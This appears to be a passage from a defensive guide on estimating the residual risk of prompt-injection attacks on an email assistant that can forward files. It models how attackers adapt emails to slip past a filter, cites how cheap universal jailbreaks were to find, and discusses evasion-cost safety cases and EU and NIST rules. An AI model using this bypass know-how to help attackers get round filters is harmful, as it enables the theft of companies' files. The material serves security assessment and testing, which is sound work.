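The vendor's 1% applies to attackers who reuse known emails. Nobody has measured the rate for attackers who adapt, but an estimate of residual risk has to include them too. The assessor can work out each group separately and add the results:

expected yearly loss = sum over groups of (campaigns a year × share that succeed × loss per success)

Suppose the company expects 1,000 campaigns a year, each a single email from someone who wants a confidential file. In 950 of them, the sender reuses a known attack. In the other 50, the sender has adapted the email to the filter beforehand, for instance by practising on a purchased copy. The cap in the mail server limits the loss to 2,000 euros per incident. (The calculation also takes for granted that the vendor's 1% measured file theft, which the buyer still has to confirm.)

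| Filter | Adaptive attackers' success rate | Successes, reused attacks | Successes, adaptive attacks | Total | Loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 1% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | €20,000 |
| On | 40% | 9.5 | 20 | 29.5 | €59,000 |
| On | 90% | 9.5 | 45 | 54.5 | €109,000 |
| Off | 90% | 380 | 45 | 425 | €850,000 |

A success rate of 1% would mean that attackers gain nothing by adapting. At 40%, their emails would work as well as the vendor's old emails did against the assistant with no filter. At 90%, they would have found emails that get past the filter and also work better on the assistant itself than the vendor's old ones.

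In the third row, adaptive attackers succeed 90% of the time with or without the filter. The filter still cuts expected successes by 87%, from 425 to 54.5, because most campaigns reuse old attacks. The vendor's 97.5% is the reduction the company would get if no attackers adapted.

### When the mix of attackers changes

The 87% depends on the share of attackers who adapt. If that share rises from 5% to 20% and adaptive attackers succeed 90% of the time, the expected number of successes is 188, of which 180 come from adaptive attackers. Without the filter there would be 500, so the filter now prevents 62% of successes. Adaptive attackers cause more than half of the successes once they make up about 1.1% of campaigns, since 11 campaigns with a 90% success rate produce about as many successes as 989 with a 1% rate.

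The two groups are also not fixed, because other attackers can reuse a new attack once it is public. If a working bypass for this filter appears on a public forum and all 1,000 attackers use it, the company should expect 900 successes, the same number as without the filter. Even if only a tenth of the 950 use the bypass, the expected total is about 139.

The total loss cannot exceed 730,000 euros a year, so the 900 case would not reach 1.8 million. The cap applies to the combined loss between two reviews, and with one review a day there can be at most 365 incidents a year. The 730,000 euro limit is the only figure here that doesn't depend on a guess about attackers, though it does depend on the assumptions behind the cap.

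A company that estimates the mix of attackers from the filter's log will undercount adaptive ones, because the filter doesn't flag the emails it misses. Employees who review outgoing files may catch some of the resulting thefts, and those cases are better evidence about adaptive attackers than even a large number of flags.

Some attackers fit neither group. A person who rewords a known email without testing it on the filter hasn't adapted to the filter, but the vendor's 1% doesn't cover the reworded email either. If rewording is common, the assessor should add a third group with its own rate.

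Keeping the groups separate also allows the loss per success to differ between them. In this example, the cap makes the loss the same for every success. Without it, an attacker who spent a week getting past the filter would probably go after something more valuable than a price list, and the 50 adaptive campaigns could account for nearly all of the loss.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The 9.5 successes from reused attacks are also uncertain. The exact interval for the vendor's test ran from 0.3% to 2.5%, or roughly 3 to 24 successes a year. If the 400 emails are 20 techniques, each in 20 wordings, and results for the same technique have a correlation of 0.5, the upper limit rises to about 11%, or 105 successes. That is more than twice as many as 50 adaptive attackers could achieve at a 90% success rate. The buyer can check for duplicates by reading the vendor's logs, so it makes sense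 to do this before paying for an adaptive test.

The number of tries can matter even more. If each of the 950 sent 50 different emails from the collection instead of one, about 375 senders, or about 40%, would succeed.

Using the low end of every range, including 1% for the adaptive rate, gives about 3 successes a year, and using every high end (without the correction for duplicates) gives about 69. If the company is also unsure whether to expect 500 campaigns or 2,000, the range widens to 2–138. These limits are cautious, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst at once.

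A common remedy is to have a computer draw a value at random from each range, repeat this thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the results. This works for the sampling error but not for the adaptive rate, because nobody knows how likely each value of that rate is. Drawing the rate evenly between 1% and 90% would produce an average of about 32 successes, but that average would only reflect the choice to draw evenly. It is better to keep separate rows for different adaptive rates.

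The number of successful attacks in any one year can differ from the expected number. If successes were independent, an average of 10 a year would mean between 4 and 17 in most years. Successes by adaptive attackers will probably cluster, because several attackers can use the same bypass, and this would make the range wider.

The assessor can often avoid estimating the adaptive rate precisely by asking what value would change the decision. Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of up to 60,000 euros a year, or 30 successes. Reused attacks account for 9.5, which leaves 20.5 for the 50 adaptive campaigns, or a success rate of 41%. The company then only needs to judge whether the adaptive rate is above or below 41%. If it is only deciding whether to buy the filter, it may not need the adaptive rate at all, since the filter prevents about 370 expected successes even if it stops no adaptive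 attackers.

### Choosing the adaptive rate

Published tests provide a reference class, a set of similar cases to start from. The class of all controls that do well on fixed attacks is too broad to help, so the assessor has to narrow it to cases where the attacker's access, feedback and budget resemble those of the expected attacker.

If outsiders can buy the email filter and see its scores, the rates for PIGuard (71%) and PromptGuard (94%) give 45 and 56.5 expected successes. Both rates are well above the 41% at which the company would change its decision, so it can decide without choosing a figure between them. Two filters tested on one benchmark are a small reference class, but there is no better one for this case.

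If outsiders can't get a copy, the rate should be lower, and there is some evidence that real attackers often have less access than researchers give them. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares research on six kinds of attack with how organisations use AI. It concludes that researchers often assume too much access to models and training data, which is limited in practice. However, it also finds that all six attacks are relevant to real systems, and warns that these systems may be exposed in ways researchers have not studied.

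A stronger claim comes from work on software that detects intruders in network traffic. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), Apruzzese and colleagues found no concrete evidence that any real attacker had evaded such software using gradients, which are calculations from inside the model. This is weak support for a low adaptive rate against the email filter, because companies might not notice a successful evasion and an attacker can adapt an email by rewriting it, without access to the filter's internals.

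The assessor should decide which input each piece of evidence affects. Access and feedback mainly change the success rate of attackers who try to adapt, while cost and motivation mainly change how many try. An assessor who halves the number of adaptive campaigns because a bypass is expensive to develop, then lowers their success rate for the same reason, has counted the expense twice. Measures outside the model should often be counted under the number of campaigns. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues from published cases that existing techniques outside machine learning, such as auditing a model's predictions, can make attacks much less likely.

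At the cautious end of the range, the filter gives no protection, and adaptive attackers succeed as often with it on as with it off. The 40% from the vendor's test does not give this success rate, because the old emails were not adapted to the assistant either. The 90% in the table is a plausible cautious value, since the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 75% and 100% of the time on two undefended models. Using 100% would add only five successes.

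It seems best to start at the high end of the range and lower the estimate only for reasons that the assessor can state and somebody else can check. For example, the assessor could lower it because the vendor doesn't sell to individuals and the filter gives senders no response. A good score on known attacks doesn't justify lowering it, because many of the controls that failed against adaptive attackers had also scored well on known attacks.

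### Worst cases and attackers' budgets

Researchers disagree about whether an estimate should take into account the resources an attack requires. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore them and consider a defence not robust if any adaptive method defeats it. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with a good cipher, which takes more than current technology can supply. They don't call a defence secure in that sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can defeat it in a day.

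Ehghaghi and colleagues think defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than achieve perfect robustness. Security engineers have long measured a system's work factor, the effort needed to break it. Real attackers have limited budgets and choose attacks by their return on investment, so an expensive attack may be nearly as good for the defender as an impossible one.

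One measure suited to this view comes from *TRACE* (2026):

cost per success = average cost per attempt / attack success rate

Suppose an attacker spends one euro to prepare and send each known attack email. Without the filter, 40% of these emails work, so each success costs 2.50 euros on average. With the filter, 1% work, so each success costs 100 euros. The filter makes reusing known attacks 40 times as expensive, which may well persuade some attackers to target another company.

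An adaptive attacker's calculation is different because most of the cost comes before the first email. Suppose a bypass costs 5,000 euros to develop and works 90% of the time, and a stolen file sells for 500 euros. An attacker who can use the bypass on only one company brings in 450 euros on average and loses money, while one who can use it on a hundred companies with the same filter brings in 45,000 euros. A buyer's risk from adaptive attackers therefore depends partly on how many other companies have bought the same product, which the buyer doesn't control. Once somebody publishes the bypass, other attackers can use it without paying to develop it.

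Jailbreaks can be very cheap to find. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested leading models from four companies with jailbreaks assembled from publicly known techniques. It defined a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, a random search found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

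At $58, the two views agree, because nobody who wants to build a weapon would give up over that amount. The figures assume the attacker already has the researchers' software. They may otherwise be too high, because the automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample, and because a skilled person does much better than a random search. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of 500 chosen by one experienced red teamer.

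Timm and colleagues give a lower limit on the cost, rather than an estimate, for the two models on which the search found nothing. In a simple version of this calculation, the rule of three implies that at most 0.3% of random combinations are universal, so a random searcher should expect to test at least 333 combinations to find one. This limit applies only to people who search the same way. The test did not include attacks that learn from the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues describe as more expensive but particularly effective against the most robust models.

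A score that combines an attack's success with the effort it took doesn't belong in the calculation of expected loss. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives each successful attack a score between 0.8 and 1, depending on how many extra steps it took, and each failure zero. If every attack on a model succeeded, but only at the last permitted step, the model would score 0.8, even though the company would lose a file in every campaign.

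If a cost estimate comes from tests that include no adaptive attacks, as in the work by Ehghaghi and colleagues, a control could look expensive to break only because nobody had looked for a cheaper attack. The estimate therefore can't serve as a lower limit on what an adaptive attacker must spend.

Worst-case testing suits decisions where a single successful attack would be intolerable, or where one attacker's bypass would quickly spread to other attackers. It is also the right basis for a vendor's claim that a product is robust. Attackers' costs matter more when there are many attackers, each successful attack does limited damage, and the company is choosing between imperfect controls. They therefore matter more for the email assistant with its 2,000-euro cap, although worst-case testing would suit it better if one email could release the entire customer database.

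The expected-loss calculation needs both worst-case testing, which gives the success rate for attackers who adapt, and economics, which helps to estimate how many attackers will make the effort.

### A safety case built on the cost of evasion

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) developed the economic approach in detail in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Their example is for a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

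The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red teamers then try to get these requests answered. The developer pays them well for successes and makes sure that they own no shares in the company. For each red teamer, the developer plots an evasion-cost curve, which shows the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting past the safeguards.

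Bans need separate treatment because a red teamer who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells red teamers when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. A second red team sets the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

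The next step is an "uplift model", which converts hours into risk. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how much damage a success does, how long people are willing to spend, and how the chance of success grows with time. They estimate that growth both without the AI model and with an unrestricted version of it. Then

risk = attempts a year × damage per success × average chance of success

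The average is over the different lengths of time that people are willing to spend. The safeguards enter through the time:

time needed with safeguards = time needed with the unrestricted model + time spent evading safeguards

The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model available minus the risk with no model at all.

Suppose 20 people a year attempt some attack. With the unrestricted model, 20 days of work gives a 10% chance of success, and less work gives none. Ten of the 20 are willing to work that long, so the expected number of successes is 1 a year. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, and only one person is willing to work 60 days in total, the expected number falls to 0.1. The risk falls in this example because few people are willing to work that long, but anyone who does still gets every answer from the model.

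Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, "some of which are false", though they believe that a developer can make all of them conservative. Each could fail in a way that makes the estimate too low:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of work | There may be a quicker route to the same harm |
| The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are evenly spread | A well-known jailbreak could attract more people |
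| Attempts are independent | People share jailbreaks, so one person's work saves time for others |
| The model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes | It might enable people who could never have succeeded, however long they worked |
| People make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They may switch to requests that the safeguards block less often |
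| People make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more | Someone with a working jailbreak may benefit from asking everything at once |

To test how much depends on the safeguards working, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a jailbreak that defeats all of them. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to pass the acceptable level. The hypothetical developer allows itself one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access, so it would have enough time.

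The delay exists because each attempt takes weeks or months. Stealing a file through the email assistant takes seconds, so a company could lose a great deal before anyone responded. Clymer and colleagues leave open the question of such fast threats. The simulation also assumes that the release doesn't change how often people make attempts or when they start. In the email example, most of the increase in risk came from other attackers using the published bypass, which raised the expected successes from 54.5 to 900.

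Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs but still consider it better than no model. An email company can use the evasion-cost curve without the rest of the model. If a vendor reports that "our testers needed 30 hours to get a file out", the buyer can compare that with the effort an attacker might spend, which isn't possible with the vendor's 1% figure.

### Cheap tests that narrow the range

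A full adaptive test may cost more than the company can spend on one filter. Several cheaper tests can still help, mostly when they find an attack that works. If a tester's email gets a file out in 6 of 10 attempts, the adaptive rate is probably at least 26%, the lower end of the exact interval. The tester should count only attempts made after choosing the email, because the success that led the tester to choose it was partly luck.

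A null result, in which the tester finds no bypass, is worth more if the test would probably have found one. Let b be the assessor's initial probability that the filter has a bypass, and d the chance that the test would find it. After a null result,

probability of a bypass = b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + 1 − b)

Suppose b, the probability that a bypass exists, is 90%. If a test with an 80% chance of finding a bypass finds none, the probability falls to 64%. If the test had a 30% chance, it falls only to 86%. If the adaptive rate is 90% with a bypass and 1% without, the expected number of successes falls from 50 to 39 in the first case and to 48 in the second. The cautious end of the range stays at 54.5 in both cases.

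The vendor can test how well the filter detects attacks its developers have not seen by leaving out one family of attacks at a time. It trains or tunes a copy of the filter without any examples of one technique, measures what share of emails using that technique the copy catches, and repeats this for each of the 20 techniques. If detection falls from 95% to 30%, an attacker with a new technique can expect to get about 70% of emails past the filter. A buyer can't run this test alone, but the vendor needs little more than computing time to do it.

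If the copies catch all 20 missing techniques, the vendor has good evidence that the filter has done more than memorise its examples. With only 20 techniques, though, the 95% upper limit on the share of new techniques the filter would miss is still about 14%. That limit applies only to techniques from the same sort of source. People devised all 20 without reference to this filter, so d is low for an attacker who designs an email to get past it.

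A tester who runs an automated search should repeat it with larger budgets, such as 10, 50 and 200 revisions of each email. If the attack success rate (ASR) rises from 5% to 15% to 30%, the search hasn't reached its limit, and the assessor should expect a determined attacker to exceed 30%. If the ASR stays near 1%, either the filter is strong or the search is not working.

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) shows how a defence's reported results can suggest that it was poorly tested. AI-Guardian was a defence for image classifiers, and its developers had reported that attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the picture. Such an attacker can practically substitute a different picture, so the attacks should have worked nearly every time. In another test, success fell from 20% to under 10% when the attacker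 could make larger changes. Carlini took both results as signs that the developers had not attacked their defence properly. His own attacks cut its robustness from the claimed 98% to 8%, with GPT-4 writing all the code under his direction.

The email tester can make a similar check by giving the attacker unlimited power, which here means typing the forwarding request as the employee. The assistant should then send the file. If it doesn't, the test setup is broken or some other control is blocking the action. The tester should also run the search with the filter off, when it should succeed often. If both checks pass, a flat ASR is some evidence, but only about that kind of search. On Qwen3-4B, the three methods that Ehghaghi and colleagues tried had success rates from 36% to 98%. A tester who had used only the weakest would have thought the model far safer than it was.

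In **a day of manual attempts**, someone who knows exactly how the filter works tries to get a file past it. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to do this with their own defences, because developers are often best placed to find the weaknesses. Carlini reports that breaking a published defence for image classifiers typically takes only a few hours, which suggests that a day is long enough for an expert, at least, to learn something.

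The value of a null result depends almost entirely on who made the attempt. The company should ask how many similar filters the tester has tried to break and how many they broke within a day. If they broke eight out of ten, d is around 80%. For an employee who has never attacked anything, d might be 10%, and a null result would barely change the estimate. The filter's developer knows it best but may want it to pass, so an outsider with the same documents is preferable.

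**Bounties.** The company or vendor offers a reward for a working bypass. A successful claim proves that a bypass exists and gives some idea of its price. An unclaimed reward may only mean that nobody tried, so the organiser needs to record how many people took part and for how long. If participants spent 1,000 hours without success, the rule of three suggests that people of their skill need at least 333 hours on average to find a bypass. At 50 euros an hour, that is about 17,000 euros. This assumes that every hour has the same chance of success, which is only roughly true because later hours may build on earlier ones.

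The reward must also compete with what a bypass would earn elsewhere. If criminals would pay 20,000 euros for one, a 1,000-euro bounty will draw few reports from people who have found one. The hypothetical developer in the safety case also watches black markets and buys jailbreaks when the price falls to what a novice might pay. The vendor of a widely used email filter is better placed than any single customer to do the same.

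## Stating the residual risk and keeping it current

The company now expects between 3 and 69 thefts a year, depending mainly on how often adaptive attackers succeed. The person who approves the assistant may read only one paragraph about the risk, and somebody may later copy that paragraph into a contract or an audit without the supporting calculation. The paragraph therefore has to show which figures come from a test and which are assumptions.

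A poor statement would be:

> The filter blocks 97.5% of attacks.

This statement is wrong even about the vendor's own test, in which the filter blocked 95% of the emails and successful attacks fell by 97.5%. The word "attacks" is a larger problem, because most readers will take it to include emails designed to get past this filter. Adding "in testing" would hardly help, because readers still wouldn't know that all the test emails were older than the filter.

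To write a better statement, the company first has to fill the gaps in the vendor's report. Suppose the logs show that every email was an attempt to steal a file, that a person checked the results, and that the emails were not variants of a few techniques. A sound statement could then read:

> This estimate covers outsiders who each send one email to steal a file. Of 400 known attack emails, 1% succeeded (95% interval: 0.3% to 2.5%). Nobody has tested the filter against attackers who adapt to it, so we assume 1% to 90% of their emails succeed. With 950 reused and 50 adapted emails a year, we expect 3 to 69 thefts. A cap in the mail server limits each loss to €2,000, so we expect to lose up to €138,000 a year, above our limit of €60,000. The estimate excludes repeated attempts and emails from colleagues' accounts. The operations director accepts this risk for filter version 4.2 until 31 January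 2027.

| Element | What a reader may wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|
| Attackers and harm covered | The estimate covers every attacker and every kind of harm |
| Attackers not covered | Nobody else poses a risk |
| Measured rate, with its interval | The true rate is exactly 1% |
| Assumed range for adaptive attackers | The measured rate applies to them too |
| Structural limit, and the component that enforces it | The filter limits the loss |
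| Person who accepts the risk | The vendor has accepted it |
| Version and expiry date | The estimate still holds after an update |

The company should report the measured and assumed rates separately. If adaptive attackers succeed 90% of the time, 54.5 of the 1,000 expected campaigns succeed, and the company could report an overall attack success rate (ASR) of 5.5%. That figure would look like a test result, although most of it comes from an untested assumption.

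The statement also makes it harder to overlook that the director is accepting an exception. At the high end, the expected loss is more than twice what the company normally tolerates. The exception lasts a few months, during which somebody could run an adaptive test. The person who accepts the risk should have the authority to pay for that test or to switch off forwarding.

The scope should be as precise as in a good research paper. Tehabsim and colleagues, for example, restrict their study to non-adaptive attackers and identify the exact release of the main detector they tested. "The vendor's current filter" would be too vague, because it will refer to a different product after the next update.

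### How a system card describes its attackers

Developers of large models describe their own tests in system cards, and a single card can contain several kinds of attacker. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes these tests of prompt injection:

| Setting | Source of the attacks | Tries | Additional safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Professional red teamers | 10 per scenario | Off and on |
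| Attacks from a Gray Swan competition | Competition participants | 1 and 15 | Off |
| Coding and graphical interfaces | An automated attacker | 200 per scenario | Off |

No attack succeeded in the browser test with safeguards on, but that result covers only ten tries per scenario. The card does not report results for 200 tries with the safeguards on.

A reader can't tell whether a test was adaptive without knowing which control the attackers were working against. As in the SkillSonar study, attacks written against the bare model are a fixed set for any safeguard the developer switches on later, however skilled the red teamers.

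The reader should ask which models were used to develop any attacks taken from a competition or an older test. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. A collection developed against less robust models can therefore make a more robust model look safer than it is.

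A buyer who compares cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should first check that the tests match in source of attacks, number of tries and safeguards. If a card omits one of these details, the buyer should ask the developer for it rather than assume that the test resembled a competitor's.

### What NIST recommends

No official text discussed here explains how a company should estimate the success rate of adaptive attackers. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and under revision, comes closest to recommending a statement like the one above.

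NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) gives two reasons for documenting residual risk: it requires the provider to fully consider the risks of deploying the product, and it tells users how the product might harm them. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) asks organisations to document these risks for both the companies that acquire an AI system and its end users.

The second chapter defines residual risks as the sum of all "unmitigated" risks. A company with a prompt injection filter could misread this, count prompt injection as mitigated, and leave it out. The usual definition, which *Framing Risk* also uses, is the risk that remains after controls are applied. It is safer because it plainly includes whatever gets past the filter.

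NIST also asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and the limits on applying their results to other conditions. For the email filter, this means recording that nobody has measured the adaptive rate. *Framing Risk* adds that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low, so a blank entry should not count as zero. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, and asks the organisation's executives to take responsibility for the decision.

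The framework calls for organisations to evaluate and document security and resilience, but does not mention adaptive attackers. Its companion Playbook, in the copy on myctrl.tools, suggests red-team exercises and tracking the time it takes to bypass a control, but these measures are also voluntary. The clearest official advice comes from CAISI, part of NIST, which writes in a technical blog post that evaluations of agent hijacking "need to be adaptive". The post is not binding.

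### What EU law requires

The current text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires that the residual risk of a "high-risk" AI system be judged acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It sets no numerical level for acceptable risk. Providers must review their risk management regularly throughout the system's life and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand.

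Article 9 does not mention adaptive testing, so a provider could set a threshold of 3% on a collection of old attack emails, and the email filter would meet it even after allowing for sampling error. But Article 9 also requires tests to ensure that the system complies with the other requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* page includes among these resilience against outsiders who try to exploit the system's vulnerabilities. Article 15 also requires, "where appropriate", measures against inputs designed to make a model err. A fixed test is weak evidence of such resilience, so a regulator could reasonably ask for more, although neither article specifies what kind of test would be enough.

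These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed many of them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The first date was originally 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, Annex III covers AI used in areas including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An assistant that drafts replies to ordinary business email probably falls outside these categories, but one that ranks job applicants might not.

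The developer of the model behind the assistant may have separate duties. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. This duty has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Adversarial testing is broader than adaptive testing because it also includes running a fixed set of attacks.

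### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how providers can meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a voluntary tool. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, so that chapter would not cover the company and probably would not cover the filter's vendor.

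Signatories commit to safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. The commitment sets a standard for the result but not a method of testing, and the code puts its detailed rules for model evaluations in an appendix. A provider that has run only a fixed test would struggle to justify claiming that it meets the standard, because people who write jailbreaks adapt them.

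The code also requires a safety margin when a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for attackers getting around the safeguards, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The assumed range for adaptive attackers serves a similar purpose in the email example.

Some of the code's reporting rules would also suit the email company. Providers estimate the probability and severity of harm, and may give each as a range, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. They compare the risk with and without safeguards. For each test, they describe how they scored it and what access and resources the testers had, and they include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. A reader can then check for weak attacks or a lenient judge without rerunning the test.

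Under the code, an executive responsible for monitoring a risk must not also run the business activities that may produce it. In the email example, a manager who promised savings from the assistant should not be the only person to review the estimate. A small company may have to ask an outsider to review it.

### When to make a new estimate

The code requires providers to write down in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the provider has to update its report. The email company can do the same, and note which part of the calculation each event affects:

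| Event | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| New version of the model behind the assistant | Success rates of reused and adapted emails, with and without the filter |
| New version or threshold of the filter | Detection rate, false-positive rate and success rates |
| New tool or permission for the assistant | Possible harm, and every assumption behind the cap |
| Published bypass | Share of attackers who will use it, and their success rate |
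| Shift in observed attacks | Number of campaigns and mix of attackers |
| Error found in a test | Every figure based on that test |

A newer model may be less resistant than the one it replaces. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the success rate across two kinds of attack rose from 2.72% on Claude Fable 5 to 8.19% on Fable 5.1, although the attacker's model had also changed. The company should therefore make a new estimate after even a minor version change, and the contract should require the vendor to announce changes. Rerunning the 400 emails is a sensible first check, but if the new version passes, the company has only renewed its estimate for reused attacks and has learned little about adaptive ones.

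The code also requires a provider that deliberately changes a model to finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market. A buyer that controls its own updates can follow the same rule. If the vendor installs updates automatically, the company may have to switch off forwarding until it has repeated the test.

When a bypass is published, other attackers can start using it at once, so the company should restrict forwarding before it tests the bypass on its own configuration and updates its risk estimate. A bypass for a different product may also matter, especially if that product is more robust than the company's own. CAISI's finding about transfer suggests this, although it concerned models rather than filters.

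A shift in attacks can be hard to see in the filter's alerts. If the filter raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, chance alone will often move that number up or down by 60. The 1,000 campaigns a year amount to about three a day, so nobody would notice a doubling from the total number of alerts. Reviewers would need to count confirmed attacks and record the technique each one used. Even then, a fall in confirmed attacks could mean either that attackers have given up or that they have found emails the filter doesn't flag.

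Errors in the tests are easy to overlook. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, the benchmark behind much of the published evidence on prompt injection, and fixed bugs in its standard scenarios. When a benchmark's maintainers correct it, anyone who relied on its results should check whether their figures change.

An expiry date guards against changes that nobody notices. The code calls for an updated report at least every six months on a provider's most capable models, with some exceptions, such as a model that hasn't changed. Article 9 requires regular review without fixing an interval, and NIST leaves the frequency to the organisation. The email company has reason to choose a short period because its high estimate exceeds its limit. It should also decide beforehand what happens when the acceptance expires. For instance, the mail server could stop forwarding files to outsiders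 unless the director renews the acceptance.

### Why a clean incident record is weak evidence

After a year without a recorded theft, the company may want to lower its estimate. How far it can do so depends on the share of thefts that it would have noticed. If thefts occur independently, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 for the expected number of *noticed* thefts in a year with none. Therefore,

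upper limit on expected thefts = 3 / share of thefts noticed

| Share of thefts that the company notices | Upper limit after a year with none recorded |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 1% | 300 |

If the company detects only 5% of thefts, a year with no detected thefts is still compatible with the 54.5 thefts expected if adaptive attackers succeed 90% of the time. If it detects 50%, such a year would be good evidence against that figure.

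People probably notice only a small share of thefts through the assistant, because these look like its normal tasks, which include forwarding files. The thefts they notice may also be the clumsy ones, so adaptive attackers may be caught less often than average.

The company can stage thefts to measure what share it notices. It could have the assistant forward 20 dummy files to an outside address that the company controls, without warning the employees who review outgoing mail. If they report 4 of the 20, the estimated share is 20%, with an exact interval of about 6% to 44%. A year with no noticed thefts would then give an upper limit of 15 thefts, or about 53 if the true share were at the low end of the interval. The staged thefts need to resemble what a careful attacker would do, or the result will be too optimistic.

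The company needs to start keeping records before an incident happens. According to the European Commission's code, information about what led to a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the provider learns of the incident. For each file the assistant forwards, the company should therefore keep the messages the assistant had read and record which versions of the filter and model were running. Otherwise, if it discovers a theft months later, it may be unable to tell whether the filter missed a malicious email or an employee made a mistake.

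Public incident records are even weaker evidence. A theft appears in them only if the victim notices it, traces it to the assistant and reports it. If victims notice 10% of thefts, trace half of those and report a tenth of what they trace, one theft in 200 becomes public, and five reports would correspond to about 1,000 thefts. The code's reporting duties would not make up for this underreporting, because they cover serious incidents such as deaths, major cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure, and the theft of a price list would rarely qualify.

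A single recorded theft can be far more informative than a year with none. If the logs show the attacker adapted the email to the filter, the company knows a bypass exists and should respond as it would to a published one. It should also search its records for earlier emails that used the same technique, since earlier thefts may have gone unnoticed.
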